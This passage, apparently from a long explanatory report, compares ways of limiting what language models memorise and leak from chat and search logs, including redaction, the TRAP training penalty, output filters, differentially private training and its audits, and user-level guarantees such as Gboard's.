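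Redaction could have prevented the best-known identification of a person from a search log. The searches that led reporters to Thelma Arnold included her town, a local subdivision and her surname, and thorough redaction would have removed all three. But it would have removed much less from the message to the insurer. Even without Daniel's name, a friend or neighbor might recognize the family from his illness, the insurer's refusal and the unpaid rent.

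Automatic redaction also misses some names, as Scatter Lab's filters did. If a log contains a million names and the software finds 98% of them, 20,000 remain. Search queries are likely to be difficult to redact because people type them without the capital letters and grammar that help a program recognize "marlow and pell" as a business.

Shilov and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research found models trained on redacted data were still vulnerable to privacy attacks. They also point out that confidential business information often contains no personal details, so a program that looks for names won't find it. Whether a phrase is confidential depends on who typed it and why, which a redaction program usually can't tell.

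How much redaction harms a model depends on what the model is for. Removing the street from "bus 14 harlow street timetable" makes the query nearly useless for training autocomplete, while a model that writes follow-up plans for patients hardly needs their names. In the experiment by Liu, Xie and colleagues described in the first section, deleting social and family details made a chatbot's replies much worse, while deleting health details did not. But they deleted them from the prompts given to a finished chatbot, not from its training data, so the effect of redacting a training log could be quite different.

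### Training against a reference model

Another approach is to change the training rather than the text. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to prevent leaks of personal information from fine-tuned models without first labeling the sensitive words. They cite Lukas and colleagues (2023) as evidence that fine-tuned models leak such information at higher rates than GPT-2 and ChatGPT did.

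Fine-tuned models memorized more of the sensitive details in their training data when the training set was small, when the learning rate was high, and when training continued after the model had stopped improving on new text. They also memorized more when they could not work out the answer from the rest of the record.

One experiment closely matches the case of a rare query in an ordinary log. Among 2,000 training examples based on invented job applications, 20 asked for the applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit number that did not appear in the application. When the researchers trained a model on those 20 examples alone, they stopped after one pass because it was no longer improving on new examples. With the full set, the other 1,980 examples kept the model improving for about ten passes, and it memorized the 20 numbers much more strongly. Stopping early is a common defense against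 memorization, but it gave the 20 numbers less protection here because the ordinary examples determined when training stopped.

TRAP, short for target reference advantage penalty, divides the records at random into two halves. The developer trains a reference model on one half in the usual way, then trains the final model on the other half. For each token, the penalty depends on the final model's advantage over the reference:

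advantage = log p(final model) − log p(reference model)

loss on the token = −log p(final model) + w · max(0, advantage − ε)

Here w sets the strength of the penalty and ε is the advantage the developer allows. Suppose the final model gives "tribunal" a probability of 0.30 after "marlow and pell carpets maternity", and the reference model gives it 0.02. The advantage is about 2.71. With w at 2 and ε at 0, the penalty is 5.42, and training pushes the probability of "tribunal" down instead of up. For "breastfeeding" after "sertraline while", the two probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.38, because both models learned the connection from other people's queries. The penalty is then only about 0.10.

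Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared TRAP with other methods by running four membership tests on each model's sensitive details. They rescaled each test's AUROC so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect detection, and reported the highest score as the leak. The table gives selected results for a model with 1 billion parameters. A lower loss on new text means better predictions.

| Method | Student essays: loss; leak | Medical cases: loss; leak |
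|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.68; 0.63 | 2.28; 0.90 |
| Training only a small adapter | 2.68; 0.27 | 3.11; 0.24 |
| Differential privacy | 2.81; 0.18 | 3.93; 0.18 |
| TRAP | 2.68; 0.21 | 2.92; 0.24 |

Weight decay, a standard remedy for overlong training, gives almost no protection. On the essays, TRAP cut the leak by two thirds compared with weight decay, with no loss of quality. On the medical cases, reaching a low leak raised the loss from 2.28 to 2.92 and nearly doubled the perplexity, from about 10 to about 19. The paper's claim of "little utility cost" fits the essays better than the medical cases, though the other effective methods reduced quality even more on those cases. Only 20 medical cases were in the training data, and chance alone can produce leak scores of up to about 0.26, so the differences between the three lowest scores mean little.

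TRAP worked best on the favorite numbers. In a 160-million-parameter model, training only an adapter left a leak of 0.51. Adding the penalty reduced it to 0.14, close to the 0.11 for an untrained model, and barely changed the loss.

The method has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. The final model trains on only half the data, but it still balanced leakage and quality better than the other methods did using all of it.

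A developer who used TRAP on a query log would also have to divide the log so that each secret is in only one half, because the penalty doesn't work otherwise. If user 20817 typed the tribunal query on two days and the two copies ended up in different halves, both models would learn it and the penalty would mostly disappear. Dividing the log by person would prevent this unless several colleagues had typed the same query. The reference model has no protection and may have memorized the other half of the log, so the developer would have to keep that model private or delete it.

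### Checking the output

A provider can also block any reply that matches the log, without changing the model. This is simple to add to a finished product, but its protection depends on what counts as a match. Ippolito and colleagues (2023), whose work Xiong and colleagues summarize, found that models often produce near-copies of their training text, which a filter for exact matches would let through. A chatbot that wrote "Marlow & Pell Carpets, maternity tribunal" would reveal as much as one that copied the query exactly.

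A looser filter catches more variants but also blocks more harmless replies, especially if it compares short queries made of ordinary words. The provider also has to keep the log, or a searchable record of it, for as long as the model is in use, which conflicts with promises to delete old chats. Blocking a reply can also reveal information. If autocomplete finishes every similar query but suggests nothing after "marlow and pell carpets maternity", a stranger may guess that the next word is in the log.

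### The measures compared

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deduplication | Most copying of long, repeated passages: from 1.926% to 0.138% of output in Lee and colleagues' test | Secrets typed once; reworded copies; with the 50-token rule, nearly all search queries | No loss of quality on web text; in a query log, loss of information about popularity |
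| Near-duplicate removal | Copying from documents that differ in a few words: from 1.926% to 0.189% of output in the same test | Secrets typed once; short queries with one changed word | No loss of quality on web text |
| Minimum-user threshold | Memorization of rare queries from the log | Sensitive queries that several people typed; attackers with several accounts | At a threshold of 5, at least 72% of AOL's distinct queries |
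| Redaction | Leaks of the names and numbers that the software finds | Missed names; life stories that identify someone; business secrets | Depends on the task: reply scores fell by 14.25 points when Liu, Xie and colleagues deleted social and family details from prompts |
| TRAP | Much of the memorization of details found in only one half of the data | Secrets that occur in both halves; possibly attackers who adapt | None on essays; nearly double the perplexity on medical cases; half the data |
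| Output filter | Replies that match the log | Close variants, if it looks only for exact matches | No measured figure; the provider must keep a record of the log |

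## What does differential privacy guarantee for a logged query?

The managers of Marlow and Pell could get around a minimum-user threshold because one more person's query could decide what the search engine suggested. Differential privacy (DP) prevents a single query from having that much influence by limiting how much it can change the probability of any training outcome, regardless of what else is in the log or what the attacker already knows.

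### The definition

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set of outcomes E,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Neighboring datasets differ by one record. D might be the log with user 20817's tribunal query and D′ the same log without it. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. E is any outcome an attacker might look for, such as a trained model that completes "marlow and pell carpets" with "maternity tribunal". The probabilities come from randomness that the developer adds to training.

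ε limits the factor by which one record can change a probability. Suppose a model trained without the tribunal query makes this completion in 1 of every 1,000 runs. With ε = 1, adding the query can raise that to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. If ε and δ were both 0, no record could have any effect, so the model would learn nothing from the log.

The parameter δ allows a small exception to this limit. An algorithm that published each record with probability 10⁻⁵ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but it would publish about 100 queries from a log of 10 million. Developers should therefore choose a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

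A record can be one query or everything that one person typed, a choice that the next section covers. Here it is one query.

### One step of private training

DP-SGD, the standard method, changes how each batch of queries affects the weights. For each query, the program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that determines how training on that query alone would move the model. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a cap C, adds up the results, and adds random noise. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, write the step as

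clipped gradient = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

noisy sum = sum of the clipped gradients + noise from N(0, σ²C²)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and σ sets the amount of noise.

In a small example, a model has two weights, the batch has two queries and the cap is 1. The model predicts the tribunal query poorly, and that query's gradient is (3, 4), with length 5. The gradient for "weather" is (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5. The program divides the first gradient by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 0.4). With σ = 1, the program adds a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. If it draws −0.7 and 1.1, the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.5), which the program uses to adjust the weights.

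Without the tribunal query, the sum before noise would have been (0.3, −0.4), a distance of 1 from (0.9, 0.4). No query can move the sum further than that, and the noise is about as large, so an observer who saw only the noisy sum could not be sure whether the tribunal query was in the batch.

In a batch of two, the noise also hides anything useful, but real batches are much larger. Mitchell and colleagues used an average of 880 emails. If 600 gradients have the maximum length of 1 and point in the same direction, their sum has length 600, while the noise in that direction is still about 1. The model can therefore learn what many people's queries have in common. The program also picks each batch at random, which strengthens the guarantee because most steps don't involve the tribunal query.

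### Many steps and later use

Every step can reveal a little more about the query. If each of T steps satisfies the definition with ε₀ and δ₀, the simplest rule for combining them (composition) gives ε = Tε₀ and δ = Tδ₀ for the whole run. For 1,000 steps with ε₀ = 0.01, ε is 10. But this rule allows for the worst case, in which every step's noise happens to favor the attacker. The advanced composition theorem excludes such extremely unlikely runs by adding a small amount δ′ to δ, and gives

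ε = ε₀ · √(2T · ln(1/δ′)) + T · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1)

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, ε for the same 1,000 steps is only about 1.6. Developers now use still tighter calculations. They usually choose ε, then work out how much noise the planned number of steps requires.

Once training is over, nobody can weaken the guarantee by studying or changing the model. Any procedure f applied to the model gives a certain result exactly when training produced one of the models for which f gives that result, and the definition already covers that event. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker who sends a million prompts, compares the answers with another leaked dataset, or fine-tunes the model to bring back forgotten text.

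This protection covers only one use of the log. A second model trained on the same queries has its own ε, and the two add up. If a company retrains every month with ε = 1 on a log that still contains last year's chats, this simple addition rule gives a total ε of 12 after a year.

### From ε to the limits of an attack

Let E be the event that a membership inference attack flags the tribunal query. If the query was in the log, the probability of E is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes

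TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The table applies this limit at a false positive rate of 1%, with δ small enough to ignore. The last column gives the highest possible AUROC, which is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit from this formula | 0.9997 |

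For ε = 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 2,981% on the true positive rate, which rules out nothing. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but it still allows a true positive rate of 99.97%. The guarantee meaningfully limits attacks only at much lower false positive rates. At a false positive rate of one in a million, an attack could detect at most 0.3% of members.

An attacker's odds that a query is in the log can rise by at most the same factor, e^ε. If the managers think there is an even chance that the tribunal query is in the log, the model can raise their estimate to at most 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. For ε = 8, it could make them almost certain.

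Measured attacks usually fall well short of these limits, because a real attacker has less information than the worst case assumes and most queries are less unusual. Differential privacy has to hold for the most exposed record in the worst possible log, against an attacker who knows every other record. The usual calculation also assumes, as Modi and colleagues point out, that the attacker sees the model after every training step, whereas most companies release only the final version.

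A developer who relies on this gap takes a risk, though, because a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work on the tested texts, whereas a proof covers every attack, including future ones. The window-based attack showed how quickly methods can improve.

### Attacks on privately fine-tuned models

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, compared four ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA trains a small adapter, and prefix-tuning and P-tuning train only artificial context that steers the model.

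In the first test, the researchers added a sentence containing the secret code "hzdh0831" to Wikipedia text. They had the model generate 1,000 candidates for the code and measured exposure by the true code's rank among them. Without DP, full fine-tuning and LoRA reached the maximum exposure. With DP, exposure fell sharply even at ε = 50, and stricter settings reduced it further, but by less.

The second test was a membership inference attack on the larger model, fine-tuned on 10,000 news items. Without DP, the AUROC was 0.978 for full fine-tuning, above 0.8 for LoRA and around 0.6 for the other two methods. With DP it was about 0.58 for all four, and lowering ε further barely changed it.

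These results are encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't explain them. At ε = 50, e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee allows an essentially perfect attack. The guarantee also covered only one example at a time, while the training set contained about 92 copies of the secret code (0.25% of the examples). For k copies, the guarantee weakens to kε, which is 92 here even when ε = 1. The noise evidently disrupted memorization in these models, but a better attack could still succeed. Du and colleagues raise this possibility because ε = 1 would allow a much higher success rate than their attack achieved.

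A stronger attack found more in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). The attacker had a reference model fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the same data. A weaker attack used only the base model as its reference. The table gives the average AUROC over four fine-tuning methods for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters.

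| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Similar to pre-training data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Stronger | Different from pre-training data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Weaker | Similar to pre-training data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Weaker | Different from pre-training data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The stronger attack's scores at ε = 0.1 are higher than a valid guarantee allows. The maximum AUROC is 0.525, or about 0.55 if neighboring datasets differ by replacing a record instead of adding one, but the averages are above 0.6, and one model fine-tuned on code reached 0.80. Either the training did not meet its stated guarantee, or something other than membership inflated the scores, such as chance or a difference between the two groups of texts. The scores at ε = 8 are within the limit, but they come from the same test and may have the same problem.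 The paper's advice to keep ε below 0.1 therefore has weak support.

The two studies also differ on which method is safest. In the first, prefix-tuning without DP memorized much less than LoRA. In the second, prefix-tuning was the most vulnerable to extraction, and LoRA was resistant with or without DP. Training settings may matter as much as the method. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites evidence that models with the same guarantee can leak quite different amounts depending on these settings.

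Differentially private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. In most of Marek and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned model could still reproduce nearly all the pre-training passages that the base model had memorized. If a provider trains a model on last year's chats without differential privacy, then privately fine-tunes it on this year's chats, the guarantee doesn't cover last year's users.

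### Why extraction needs its own measure

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu and colleagues argue that a limit on distinguishing two logs says too little about whether a model will output a given text. They start from an earlier result on an attacker who tries to guess a secret from the model:

chance of a correct guess ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Here p₀ is the chance of guessing correctly without the model. The table gives the limit for three invented secrets, again ignoring δ.

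| Secret | p₀ | Limit for ε = 1 | Limit for ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| One of 1,000 equally likely employers | 0.1% | 0.27% | 75% |
| "Breastfeeding" after "sertraline while" | 40% | 64% | 99.95% |

A guarantee with ε = 8 is thus nearly useless against a membership test but still protects a long random number. The protection is much weaker if the attacker can check many guesses, because p₀ is then the probability that at least one of them is correct. With 1,000 guesses at the nine-digit number, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success rises to about 0.3%.

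DP limits how much training on a query can raise the model's probability of producing it above p₀, the probability without that query in the training data. Extraction depends on the final probability, so even a model with a very small ε may produce a text that was already easy to predict. This matters a great deal for copyright, because a publisher objects to a copied page however the model came to produce it. It matters less for the person who typed "sertraline while breastfeeding", because the model could have learned that completion from other people's queries.

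Nobody can calculate p₀ for most real queries. A stranger would be very unlikely to guess "marlow and pell carpets maternity tribunal", but managers who recently dismissed a pregnant employee might think of it at once. The same ε therefore gives the employee much weaker protection against those managers than against a stranger.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails with different values of ε. DP reduced the share of text an attacker could extract, but lowering ε did not reduce it by orders of magnitude, especially for passages of only ten tokens. Some of the text that could still be extracted was probably predictable, because the researchers could also extract some passages from emails they had left out of fine-tuning. They found that the texts most exposed to membership inference were often not the ones most exposed to extraction, so a developer has to test for both.

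### Auditing the guarantee with canaries

A privacy proof applies to the algorithm on paper, and a programming error can make the guarantee false for the actual program. If the program enlarges the clipped gradients but adds only enough noise for the original cap, or clips the batch instead of each query, the model may still train normally while its real ε is higher than stated. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes the purpose of an audit as checking how closely an implementation meets its theoretical guarantee.

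The auditor inserts canaries into the training data, keeps similar ones out, and runs a membership inference attack on both groups. *SnapAudit* (2025) gives the usual formula, which turns the attack limit around:

measured ε = ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose an attack flags 200 of 1,000 inserted canaries and 10 of 1,000 that the auditor kept out. The measured ε is ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0. To allow for chance, the auditor uses a low estimate of the true positive rate and a high estimate of the false positive rate, which here gives about 2.3. This result would be strong evidence against a developer's claim that ε = 1. It would be consistent with a claim that ε = 8, but it would not show that the real value was 2.3, because an audit gives only a minimum for the true ε. The maximum comes from the proof, which applies if the program follows the algorithm.

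Early audits required training a model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without a canary. Newer methods insert many independent canaries into one training run, which makes auditing a large model practical.

An audit's result depends heavily on the canaries. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an audit of an image model with a stated ε of 8 measured only 0.148 with randomly chosen canaries, or 0.477 when the researchers privately fine-tuned a model already trained on public images. Modi and colleagues cite other audits of DP-SGD that came within 30% of the calculated ε, so the low measurements may not mean that the guarantee is far too pessimistic. Some of those other audits assumed more power than a real attacker would have.

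Language models need different canaries. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audited a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned with DP on a set of conversations, using canaries made of tokens that never occurred in those conversations. Mitchell and colleagues at Google instead used emails that a model had written with unusual word choices. They fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters on Enron emails, adding so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. Even that little noise considerably reduced the measured leak. Only the model-written emails still reached the researchers' threshold for an alarm, which was detecting 75% of inserted canaries at a 25% false positive rate. Random tokens, real emails and invented personal details did not reach it, so an audit with any of them would have passed a model that leaked.

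Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious examples during training, and proved that it leaves the calculated ε unchanged. Audits that had found substantial leaks without the filter measured an ε close to 0 with it. The researchers accept that the filter may have made training more private, or may only have removed the canaries that the audits relied on.

### Harms outside the guarantee

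DP limits how much adding or removing one query can change the trained model, so it can't protect a secret that many people typed. If five employees of Marlow and Pell search for the tribunal and ε is 1, the guarantee for their five queries together has ε = 5, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. As with a minimum-user threshold, the managers may learn of the claims, although the model still reveals little about whether any one of the five typed the query. Auditors can test for this kind of leak by inserting several copies of each canary.

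The guarantee also allows a model to learn general patterns and apply them to individuals. A model might learn from thousands of other people's chats that questions about certain side effects usually come from people who take epilepsy medicine. Someone could then show it a mother's forum post about her son's symptoms and get a correct guess about his illness. DP ensures that her logged message had little influence on that guess, but the model could make the same guess even if she had never used the chatbot.

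Private training also does not protect the log itself. An employee can still read it, a court can order the company to keep it, and a software bug can expose it to strangers. DP-SGD would not have stopped Iruda's leaks, which came from its message database.

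## Should the guarantee cover one query or one person?

A guarantee that covers one query limits what a model reveals about that query, but most people leave many queries in a log. In the week after her tribunal search, user 20817 might also have searched for maternity pay, an employment lawyer and her manager's name. A model could reveal very little about any one of these queries and still reveal that she was preparing a claim, because all of them affected its weights. The developer therefore has to choose a privacy unit, usually one record or everything one person contributed.

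### What each guarantee compares

Both guarantees use the inequality from the previous section but differ in which datasets count as neighbors. In that section, neighbors differed by one record, so the guarantee was example-level. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines user-level DP, in which two datasets are neighbors if adding or removing all of one person's records turns one into the other. In the log extract from the first section, forming a user-level neighbor by removing user 20817 means removing all four of that user's rows, not only the tribunal query.

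An example-level guarantee still gives each person some protection, which weakens with every record they add. Removing k records one at a time takes k steps, and each step can multiply a probability by e^ε and add δ. The factors also multiply the added δs, so δ grows much faster than ε. The result is the simple group privacy bound:

ε for k records = kε

δ for k records = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

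The table applies it to a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ per record.

| Records from one person | ε for that person | δ for that person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 3.7 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 in a million |
| 50 | 50 | Above 1, so no limit |

For someone with 50 records, ε is far too high to limit a realistic attack, and δ is above 1, so there is no formal limit either. With these values, the bound gives no guarantee to anyone with 24 or more records.

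The simple bound holds for every example-level algorithm, so it takes no account of how DP-SGD works. Suppose a person has ten records and each has a 1% chance of entering a given batch. About 90% of batches then contain none of the ten, 9% contain one, and only 0.4% contain two or more. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, used this to calculate the exact worst case for DP-SGD. Their method measures how easily an attacker could distinguish

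T draws from N(0, σ²) and T draws from N(X, σ²), where X follows Binomial(k, p)

Here T is the number of training steps, p is the chance that a record enters a batch, and X is the number of the person's records in the batch. In a test with 2,000 steps and up to ten records per person, ε grew almost in proportion to the number of records under the exact calculation, but exponentially under the general bound. The general bound grows so fast because a small final δ requires a far smaller δ for each record, which raises ε. People with more records still get weaker protection under the exact calculation, but the guarantee weakens more slowly.

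### Two routes to user-level privacy

The first route keeps ordinary DP-SGD and adds enough noise to hide a group of records. Chua and colleagues call it group privacy.

1. The developer chooses a cap k and keeps at most k records from each person.
2. A program calculates how much noise would hide k records together.
3. The developer runs DP-SGD on the remaining records, clipping each record's gradient and adding the larger amount of noise.

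The second route, user-wise DP-SGD, changes the training step itself.

1. The program picks a random group of people instead of a random batch of records.
2. It picks up to k records from each of these people and averages each person's gradients.
3. It clips each person's average to the length C, adds up the results, and adds noise.

Suppose the program picks three of user 20817's queries, with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4) and (0.3, 1.2). Their average is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so with C = 1 the program shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). She can move the sum by at most 1, however many queries she typed. The first route needs more noise because it would clip the three gradients separately, and if all three entered the same batch they could move the sum by up to 3.

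Averaging can also reduce the noise directly. If 16 of a person's records have gradients of length 1 that point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about a quarter. The developer can then set C to a quarter, which reduces the noise in proportion. If the 16 records are nearly identical, their average still has a length of about 1, so the noise stays the same. Averaging should therefore work best for people who use a chatbot for many unrelated tasks.

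A per-person guarantee is harder to build, though. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), the developer has to carry user identifiers through the whole data pipeline, and none of the well-known libraries for private training offered a ready-made method.

### Results on office email

Chua and colleagues tested both routes on 240,173 Enron emails, treating each sender as one person. The average sender had 13.2 emails, but the median was 2 and the maximum 5,049. (They counted an email to several people once for each recipient, which inflates the totals for senders who wrote to groups.)

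With such an uneven distribution, ε is hard to interpret without its unit. If ε is 1 for each email, the simple bound gives the median sender ε = 2, which is stronger than a user-level guarantee with ε = 8. The same bound gives the busiest sender ε = 5,049.

The researchers fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 by training a small adapter. The table gives the perplexity on held-out emails (lower is better) for different values of k, the number of emails per sender.

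| Guarantee | Group: k = 2 | Group: k = 5 | Group: k = 10 | User-wise: k = 2 | User-wise: k = 5 | User-wise: k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 | 34.37 | 35.02 | 34.01 |
| ε = 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 | 31.31 | 31.92 | 31.32 |
| ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 29.87 |
| No privacy | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 | 22.87 | 19.67 | 18.64 |

With ten emails per sender, the group method had a perplexity of 28.51 at ε = 8, a fairly loose guarantee. That is 46% higher than the 19.53 reached without privacy. Chua and colleagues did not train a model with example-level privacy on the same emails, so the increase reflects the whole effect of differential privacy, not just the added effect of protecting people instead of emails.

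In the group method, a larger k gives the model more varied text but requires more noise. Without noise, more emails per sender always helped. At ε = 1 and ε = 3, five emails per sender worked better than ten, while at ε = 8 ten worked slightly better. User-wise training avoids most of this trade-off because its noise doesn't depend on k. According to the paper, a larger k consistently improves user-wise training, but on the Enron emails five per sender gave worse results than two in all three private settings.

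Results also depended on which text was chosen from each sender. The group method did best with each sender's longest emails. User-wise training did best when all of a sender's emails were joined together and random stretches were taken from the combined text, even though a stretch could run from one email into the next. This worked better than choosing whole emails at every value of ε.

After further tuning, user-wise training reached a perplexity of 33.36 at ε = 1 and 28.32 at ε = 8, compared with 33.50 and 28.51 for the group method. Chua and colleagues conclude that user-wise training is better, but the differences are below 1%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a better result for the group method, 28.23 with each sender's ten longest emails, which would reverse the order at ε = 8. On a second dataset, book summaries with one book as the unit, the two methods differed by less than half a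 percent.

A more elaborate version of user-wise training has the best theoretical accuracy. It adds less noise when most people's average gradients are nearly the same, and stops without a result when they aren't. It would have helped Chua and colleagues only if the gradients had differed by less than a tenth of the clipping length. They differed by about the full clipping length, so the method was unusable on this data.

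### Hundreds of thousands of people

The Enron dataset has only about 18,000 senders. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on about 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. They also used 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites, treating each website as a user. They removed text from both sources, and near-copies of it, from the pre-training data so that the model would not learn from it before fine-tuning.

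The two routes were compared using the same amount of computation, measured by the number of gradients calculated. For the group method, a good cap was roughly the median number of examples per user, about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news data. A developer can estimate this median privately before training instead of testing many caps. User-wise training worked better when each step included more people before taking more text from each person. At ε = 4 on Stack Overflow, this held up to 512 people per step, each contributing one example.

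User-wise training did at least as well as the group method in every Stack Overflow test, and its advantage was largest with strict privacy and a large computing budget. Results on the news data are less clear. The 2024 paper reports that user-wise training did especially well there when ε was small, but in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, a 2025 article on the same research, Ganesh and Charles name strict privacy on the news data as an exception to its advantage. In both accounts, private fine-tuning by either method beat the unchanged pre-trained model.

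A company couldn't quote the ε values from these experiments as guarantees. Both studies calculated the noise as if the program had drawn each batch independently at random, but for speed they shuffled the data and went through it in order. Shuffling can give weaker privacy than random sampling, and Charles and colleagues warn against reporting guarantees for sensitive data on this basis. For the news data, they also assumed ten times as many websites as they had. These shortcuts affect comparisons between the two routes less than they affect the absolute values of ε.

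In 2024, Charles and colleagues described their study as the largest experiment on user-level privacy so far, and no larger comparison of the two routes appears to have followed. Their model is small by the standards of current chatbots, so it is unclear whether the same rules for choosing k would hold for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Units smaller than a person

Much research guarantees privacy for a unit smaller than one person's data. Chua and colleagues noted in 2024 that most evaluations of private language models had treated each text record as the unit. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) used one prompt. Google's VaultGemma, covered in the next section, has a guarantee for each sequence of tokens, not each person. A sequence can be shorter than a conversation. If a conversation fills six sequences, then under the simple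 bound, ε = 8 per sequence becomes ε = 48 for the conversation.

In a search log, protecting each query may be enough for someone who typed a secret only once. The appeal letter to the insurer needs a larger unit, because Daniel's name and illness recur in every draft. A developer could protect each conversation, which would cover all the drafts written in one chat. If his mother opened a new chat a week later and explained the situation again, the new chat would count as a second unit.

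Only user-level privacy covers everything a person wrote. It matters most when the person's presence in the training data is itself secret. Example-level privacy did not reliably hide that presence in the user-inference experiments on Enron. User-level privacy would especially degrade a small debt charity's model, though, because the charity has few clients whose shared patterns could outweigh the noise.

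### Gboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the largest known product with user-level guarantees. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes the aim as a model that would be nearly the same if Google added or removed all of one user's training examples. Google trains the keyboard's language models by federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model on its own text and returns only the change in the weights. The system clips each phone's change, sums the changes from thousands of phones, and adds noise, much as in user-wise DP-SGD.

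Google can't choose the phones at random, because a phone takes part only when it meets conditions such as charging and being on an unmetered connection. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system therefore uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm whose guarantee doesn't rely on random selection. DP-FTRL coordinates the noise across rounds so that some of it later cancels out. The guarantee depends on how many times a phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns. A timer on each phone enforces a wait between turns.

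In February 2022, Google launched a Spanish model for Spain with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By February 2024, it had launched more than 30 models in at least 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, according to *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024). Two models had the lowest ε, including one for Portuguese in Brazil. Google trained the Brazilian model in 2,000 rounds over 14 days. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round and no phone took part more than twice, so at least 12 million phones must have participated.

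Languages with fewer users get weaker guarantees because each phone is used in training more often. Xu and colleagues estimated that their models' populations ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. With a million phones and 6,500 used per round, a phone can go at most 153 rounds before it is used again. A training run of 3,000 rounds would then use each phone about 20 times, compared with at most two in Brazil.

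Xu and Zhang class ε = 10 as reasonable and ε = 1 as strong, but the attack limits in the previous section differ greatly between these levels. At ε = 0.994, one phone's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, plus δ, while at ε = 13.69 the factor is about 880,000. Each ε covers only one model. Google replaced its model for Spain with versions at ε = 5.37 and then 3.42, so simple addition gives a total ε of about 17.7 for a phone that helped train all three models.

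In July 2025, Xu and Zhang reported in *Synthetic and federated* that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data now had differential privacy guarantees, but they did not give new values of ε. Google had also adopted a newer way of coordinating the noise, which *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than the earlier method.

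Gboard shows that a working product can offer user-level privacy, and Google has published the code for its privacy calculations. But its 2023 models had only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and mainly suggested or ranked words. Millions of people type the same common phrases, so the models can learn those phrases despite the noise. A chatbot has to learn from far longer and more varied text.

### Who counts as one person?

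Logs identify accounts or devices, not people. Gboard's guarantee applies in practice to a device, so someone who types on a phone and a tablet counts as two users. By the simple bound, a guarantee of ε = 2 per account becomes ε = 6 for a person with three accounts. A company could link the accounts before training, but might have to collect more information about its users to do so.

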